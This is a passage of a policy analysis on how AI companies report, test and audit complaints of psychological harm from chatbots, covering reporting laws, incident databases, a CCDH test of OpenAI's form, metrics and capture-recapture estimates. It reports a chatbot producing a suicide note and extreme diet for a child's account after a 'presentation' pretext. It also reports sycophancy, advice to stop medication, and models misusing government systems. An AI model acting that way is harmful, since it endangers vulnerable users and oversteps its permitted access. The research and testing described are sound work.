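Few laws require an AI company to report an incident to the authorities, and most of them were written with catastrophes in mind. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of May 2026, AI incident reporting was mandatory only in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York. The table also includes California's law on companion chatbots, which requires annual statistics.

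| Law | Event or information to report | Deadline | In force | Can one user's complaint trigger a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Deaths and serious harm to physical or mental health, among others | 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm to health | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, if the harm is serious and the company suspects its model caused it |
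| California SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, dangerous security breaches and loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 | Hardly ever |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | 72 hours | 2027 | Hardly ever |
| California SB 243 | Number of referrals to crisis services, and the company's suicide protocols | Yearly from July 2027 | January 2026 | No |

The EU rules come closest to covering psychological harm. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category that includes the most powerful models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Under the Act, serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to a person's health. A voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines and states that health can mean mental health. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed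 the code, but Meta has refused.

Companies that sign the code also agree to make it easier for users to report serious incidents. The code lists user feedback and anonymous reporting channels among its examples of ways to monitor a model. These provisions give a company a reason to connect its support desk to the staff who write to the AI Office.

Suppose a mother in Lyon emails OpenAI that her son is in hospital with psychosis after ChatGPT told him to stop his medication. If staff read the log and think it reasonably likely that the model contributed to serious harm, OpenAI should send a first report within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement. It doesn't have to prove the cause by then, just as a device maker must report before its engineers have finished investigating. But if support replies with instructions for changing ChatGPT's personality, OpenAI may never consider whether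 the case should be reported.

Milder cases would probably not count. Brooks spent three weeks in a delusion and suffered lasting damage to his reputation, yet his case might not meet a strict test of serious harm to health. Mengesha and colleagues criticise the Act's definition for excluding many harms that are serious by common-sense standards. They also note that the EU's reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. A user might never learn that their complaint led to a report.

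The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A general chatbot doesn't normally fall into that category.

SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. Its main test of catastrophic risk is whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through one of a short list of dangers such as biological weapons. Members of the public can report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but a report of a delusional spiral would fall outside the office's remit. If a chatbot drove 60 users to suicide in separate conversations, the company might not have to report the deaths under this law, because they wouldn't arise from one incident.

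SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which may include some general assistants. Operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and the state will publish the yearly number of referrals without personal details. That number will be a poor measure of harm, since it rises both when more users are in danger and when chatbots get better at recognising them. A user like Small, whose chatbot invented a soulmate, could go through an entire spiral without being counted if she never expressed suicidal thoughts.

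The law also lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires crisis referrals but no report to the state.

In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a US government task force on AI, announced that companies across the industry must immediately report incidents and fix them. The announcement came after Anthropic's models had misused government computer systems, so the mandate was probably not meant for complaints about a chatbot's effect on its users.

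### Counting harm from public databases

Where companies don't have to report, researchers often use public collections of news stories. The two largest are the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both skew towards sudden, dramatic events covered in English. A suicide that leads to a lawsuit is likely to appear, while months of dependence that end a marriage probably won't unless the user talks to a journalist.

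Mengesha and colleagues tested what such sources can show about self-harm. They asked how many conversations with US users seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm contained a reply that encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them, and compared 2024 with 2025.

The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, only six described individual people, while three were safety tests and three were summaries of a wider problem, including OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. In the OECD monitor, matches rose from eight to 77, but most were duplicates or general stories. After the researchers removed these, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

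They then estimated the true numbers in three steps.

1. **Users.** They started from ChatGPT's published user numbers, its share of the market and the share of its users who live in the US. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. **Conversations about suicide or self-harm.** They applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Over each full year, this came to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
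3. **Harmful replies.** From OpenAI's test results, they assumed that 60 percent of replies were unsatisfactory until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times as many |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
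| Those with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The researchers estimate that each conversation had become safer, but so many more people were using chatbots that there were still 1.6 million more harmful conversations. A reader who saw only the databases would conclude that chatbots had become far more dangerous. The researchers call the combination of safer conversations and growing total harm "mitigating". Allowing for uncertainty, they gave it a weight of 58.6 percent, against 9.8 percent for "escalating", in which each conversation also becomes more harmful. The remaining 31.6 percent was unclassifiable.

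The estimate depends heavily on OpenAI's data. The researchers assumed that every chatbot's users and replies resembled ChatGPT's, although Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, is designed to be especially engaging. OpenAI's test used deliberately challenging conversations, so its 60 percent rate of harmful replies is probably too high for ordinary ones. The evidence that the rate improved also comes entirely from OpenAI's own tests. If the rate had stayed at 60 percent throughout 2025, the total would have been 7.2 million instead of 4 million.

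Delusional spirals would be even harder to count this way, because one spiral can span hundreds of conversations. Mengesha and colleagues accept that incident reports work poorly for harms people rarely make public, and recommend surveys and company data instead.

### Sharing data on adverse events

Moore and colleagues propose that AI companies use secure repositories to share anonymised data on adverse events with independent researchers and public health authorities. The data would include confirmed cases and borderline ones, in which a user's conversations looked worrying but nobody reported harm. Companies would also commit to publishing the results of their safety experiments in peer-reviewed journals or conferences, whatever the outcome.

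The borderline cases are the most valuable part of this proposal. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group in their own study. With records of users who had similar conversations but stayed well, researchers could look for how those users differed from the ones who were harmed. They might find, for example, that a chatbot's claims of sentience matter more than its flattery, or that neither matters much if the user sleeps properly.

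Privacy is a serious objection, particularly for borderline cases, because those users never complained and may not know that anyone considers their conversations worrying. As with device reports, removing names isn't enough to protect them. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details from their own logs and still decided not to release them in full. A company could reduce the risk by sharing labels, dates and outcomes, but letting only approved researchers read the text, on the company's secure system and with the user's consent.

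Like the device database, the data would also contain many events that the product didn't cause. Researchers can't investigate the cause without such cases, but if a company shared 10,000 borderline ones, a news outlet might report them as 10,000 victims. Repositories should therefore keep confirmed and borderline cases apart and include the number of users.

Liability may be the hardest obstacle, since anything a company discloses could help someone sue it. In their December letter, the attorneys general demanded that companies publish more about their incidents, but they also used OpenAI's own explanation of its failed April 2025 update as evidence that developers know sycophancy can endanger users. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from this that it is safer not to disclose incidents.

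Lawmakers could ease this conflict by stating that a report is not in itself an admission of fault, as the US device rules do. This protection should cover the act of reporting but not the underlying evidence. If it also covered chat logs and support emails, a company could keep Brooks from using his own complaint as evidence by sending it to a repository.

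## Testing whether a channel works

An outsider can test a reporting channel by sending reports and waiting for the answers. The company can also follow each report through its own records and estimate how many harmed users never reported the harm.

### The Center for Countering Digital Hate test

In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested OpenAI's content form. They opened a ChatGPT account as Mimi, an invented 13-year-old girl from Dublin, and used a VPN to set the account in Ireland. They kept the default settings except for "Improve model for everyone", which they switched off so that OpenAI would not train on the harmful replies they expected.

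On September 16, the researchers held two conversations with GPT-5, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about eating disorders. When the chatbot did not readily comply, they sometimes wrote that the material was for a presentation. The chatbot then produced a fictional suicide note from Mimi to her parents and a five-day version of an extreme diet, with a warning that the diet was unsafe without medical supervision. The researchers counted a reply as harmful if it could enable self-harm, suicide or an eating disorder, or if it made such behaviour seem normal or positive.

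The next day, they reported the 20 most harmful replies one at a time. For each, they chose "Violence and self-harm" and the matching narrower category. They then watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks.

OpenAI replied to one of the 20 reports, on September 24. Its message did not identify the report, address what ChatGPT had written or offer any next step. The other 19 reports received no reply, not even the acknowledgement that OpenAI now promises to people who use the form. CCDH's account includes no comment from OpenAI. The group published its findings while the European Commission was still considering whether to place ChatGPT under stricter rules, according to Brandstätter (2025), in *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*.

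These reports should have been easy to sort because they came from a child's account, were about suicide or starvation, and fitted a category on the form.

### What one reply in 20 can show

One reply to 20 reports is a rate of 5 percent. If OpenAI handled each report independently, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true reply rate runs from about 0.1 to 25 percent. The result therefore can't distinguish a company that answers almost nobody from one that answers a fifth of its reports. But a company that answers half of its reports would send one reply or none in only about one such test in 50,000.

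The reports may not have been independent, since they all came from one account on one day. OpenAI might have merged them into a single case and sent one answer for all 20, which would explain why the message named no particular report. Or a spam filter might have discarded everything after the first few. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

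Here n is the number of reports, and ρ measures how similarly the company treats reports from the same account, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identically). With 20 reports and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1.9, so the test would provide about as much information as two unrelated reports. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real value of ρ.

A missing reply also doesn't prove that nobody read the report. A reviewer may have passed Mimi's reports to the safety team without writing back, or replied after the two weeks were over. Nor does a reply prove that a person read the report. Allan Brooks received several replies from OpenAI before there was any sign that a person had read his email. CCDH could measure whether OpenAI answers people, which matters to someone in distress, but not whether it learns from their reports.

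The wording of a company's promise determines whether an outsider can test it. OpenAI aims to review and remove illegal content in the UK "as swiftly as possible" once it becomes aware of it, but no particular length of delay would clearly break that promise. Its UK target of finishing reviews within 10 business days is more specific. CCDH happened to wait 10 business days, but this didn't test the target because Mimi's account was in Ireland. Even in the UK, OpenAI doesn't promise to tell every reporter that a review is over.

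### A stronger outside test

CCDH tested only OpenAI, and no comparable test of Anthropic, Google or Meta appears to be public. Anyone repeating the test could send one report from each of 100 accounts over several weeks, and include a different reference number in each to match replies to reports. If five of the 100 reports received an answer, the response rate would again be 5 percent, but the confidence interval would narrow to 1.6–11.3 percent.

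However, support agents who handle invented reports have less time for real people in crisis. OpenAI also requires people who use its form to attest that their information is truthful. CCDH reported replies that ChatGPT had really written, but someone testing how a company handles reports of psychological harm would usually also have to invent a breakdown.

Following real complaints would be better. A support group such as the Human Line Project could ask members who plan to write to a company to record the date, the text of their message and every reply. These members would not be typical of all harmed users, but the company could not dismiss their reports as fake.

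Outsiders can also test whether reports change the model. Suppose researchers find 40 faults in a chatbot, report a random 20 and retest all 40 three months later. If the company has fixed 12 of the reported faults and 11 of the others, the reports probably made little difference, because new versions fix many faults anyway. If it has fixed 16 of the reported faults and six of the others, the reports probably helped. The faults need to be quite different from each other, because a general fix that removed both reported and unreported faults would hide the effect of the reports.

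### Four measures for the company

A company can see what outsiders have to guess, such as when someone opened a report and where it went next. Four measures track most of a report's path through the company, but staff can game each of them.

| Measure | Formula | How staff could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first human reading | Time a person opens the report − time it arrived | Open reports without reading them, or leave unread ones out of the average | Require a one-line summary, and publish the share still unread after 24 hours |
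| Share escalated correctly | Reports rightly escalated ÷ all reports that needed escalation | Escalate everything | Also publish reports rightly escalated ÷ all reports escalated |
| Share linked to a change | Reports linked to a model or product change ÷ all reports with a confirmed flaw | Credit each new model to old complaints, or confirm very few flaws | Require a test that the old version fails and the new one passes |
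| Share told the outcome | Reporters told what staff found and did ÷ all reporters who left contact details | Count "We have reviewed your report" as an outcome | Ask a sample of reporters what they learned |

Unread reports can badly distort the first measure. If staff open eight of ten reports within four hours and never open the other two, the average for the eight looks excellent, but the problem is visible in the share unread after 24 hours, which is 20 percent.

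For the second measure, someone has to decide which reports should have been escalated. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive and 100 of them need escalation. Staff escalate 150, including 80 of those 100. They have caught 80 percent of the reports that needed escalation, and 53 percent of the reports they escalated needed it. The company can find the 20 missed reports only by rereading closed cases. A random sample of 200 from the 850 reports that staff did not escalate would contain about five of them, enough to show that staff miss some reports but not to estimate precisely how many. Since even clinicians agree only moderately on what such accounts describe, two people should judge each case independently.

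Changes to a model take time, so the third measure will always look poor for recent reports. GPT-5, for example, came out about five months after enthralled users wrote to Sam Altman. A company should therefore group reports by the month they arrived and follow each group for at least a year. A low share isn't always a bad sign, because many people may report a flaw the company has already fixed.

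Whether the company tells users the outcome of their reports is the measure that users can check for themselves. The support agent's admission to Brooks of "a critical failure in the safeguards" would not by itself meet this measure.

The company can also send itself test reports. Once a week, a manager could email the ordinary support address with a message modelled on Brooks's and track what happens to it. Unlike CCDH, the manager would see where the report stopped, and could reveal the test before a crisis specialist spent time on it.

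None of these measures includes people who never report. If a company moved its form three menus deeper, it would receive fewer reports, staff would read them sooner, and all four results might improve. So the company also needs to estimate how many cases it misses.

### Estimating unreported cases

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then making a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a tenth of all the fish. A company can use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many users were harmed by comparing two lists. The first contains users who reported harm, and the second contains users whose conversations its classifiers flagged and whose cases a reviewer confirmed.

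In an invented example, a company has 400 reported cases and 1,000 found by classifiers in one month, and 50 people appear on both lists.

total cases ≈ reported × found by classifiers ÷ on both lists = 400 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 8,000

The classifiers found 50 of the 400 people who reported, or 12.5 percent. If they also found 12.5 percent of everyone harmed, their 1,000 cases imply a total of 8,000. Reports would then account for 400 of the 8,000, or 5 percent. The two lists together contain 1,350 people, which would leave about 6,650 whom the company never noticed.

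An overlap of only 50 people makes the estimate imprecise. A standard correction for small samples lowers it slightly to about 7,870, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 5,900 to 9,800. That interval accounts only for random error, not for the larger risk that the method's assumptions are wrong.

The most important assumption is that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. People who write openly about their distress may be easier for a classifier to flag and also more likely to complain. The company might also connect the lists by showing a link to the reporting form whenever a classifier detects a crisis. In both cases the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. If 100 people were on both lists instead of 50, the formula would give 4,000.

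The estimate can also be too high if too few people appear on both lists. Happy, deluded users might trigger classifiers for months without complaining, while people who have recovered write in about calm conversations that no classifier flagged. With 25 people on both lists, the estimate would be 16,000. Missed matches also raise the estimate. A father who reports his daughter's breakdown may not know which email address she used, so the company could count her as two people.

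A mix of obvious and hidden cases can mislead the company even if its lists are otherwise sound. Suppose the true total is 8,000 cases, divided as follows.

| Kind of case | True number | Reported | Found by classifiers | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 2,000 | 300 | 800 | 120 |
| Hidden | 6,000 | 100 | 200 | About 3 |
| All | 8,000 | 400 | 1,000 | About 123 |

The formula gives about 3,250 cases for the bottom row, less than half the true number, but it comes close to the right answer when applied to each kind separately. A company could therefore make separate estimates for, say, users who mention distress and users who don't. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because an overlap of three people is too small to rely on, and some users may never appear on either list.

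False alarms inflate the estimate. If reviewers skipped the confirmation step and only 500 of the 1,000 flagged users had suffered harm, the correct estimate would be 400 × 500 ÷ 50, or 4,000. Both lists must also cover the same period and use the same definition of harm.

A third list, which could come from a random survey like the one Arturo Béjar's team ran at Instagram, would help the company check for dependence between the first two. Without a third list, the company can still compare the overlap between the first two over time. Suppose 5 percent of the cases that classifiers found also led to a report before the company redesigned its form, and 10 percent did afterwards. The new form is probably working better, as long as the classifiers and the link to the form stayed the same.

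### Outside audits of complaint handling

The public would have more reason to trust such figures if an independent auditor checked them. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have each promised to have an outside auditor and an internal team checking the safety of their models by the end of 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This commitment follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement they signed in September. The commitment does not appear to cover complaint handling.

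*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, a company team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The controls are meant to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop models from hacking other systems. This list does not include users' complaints. An auditor could argue that sycophancy is an alignment problem and that complaints are evidence of it, but nothing in the summary requires a company to agree.

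Companies may also have considerable freedom to choose what the auditor examines. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires, and warns that customers could mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the warning is sound. A company could pass an audit of its defences against hacking while its support desk told people in crisis how to change the chatbot's personality.

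The companies aim to have board committees review compliance by January 31, 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The White House also did not announce any way to enforce the accord. When President Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he did not include the Federal Trade Commission, which collects consumers' complaints (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

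EU law offers a firmer basis because the Digital Services Act requires audits of ChatGPT, at least for search. These audits could cover complaint handling if the Act's reporting rules apply to ChatGPT, which is disputed, or if OpenAI presents its reporting channel as a way to reduce risks to mental well-being. In the second case, approved researchers could also request data to judge whether the channel was adequate, under provisions that Vermeulen and Lemoine describe.

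An auditor examining complaint handling would need to choose the cases, because a company could otherwise supply the ones it handled best. Reading 60 randomly chosen harm reports would be a reasonable start. Even if the auditor found that staff had mishandled none of the 60, they could still have mishandled up to about 5 percent of all harm reports, at 95 percent confidence.

The sample should come from all support mail, since a complaint like Brooks's may be filed under personality settings. If a million messages a week included 5,600 harm reports, as assumed earlier, the auditor would have to read about 10,700 messages to find 60. Software could do most of the sorting, as long as people also read a sample of the messages it rejected.
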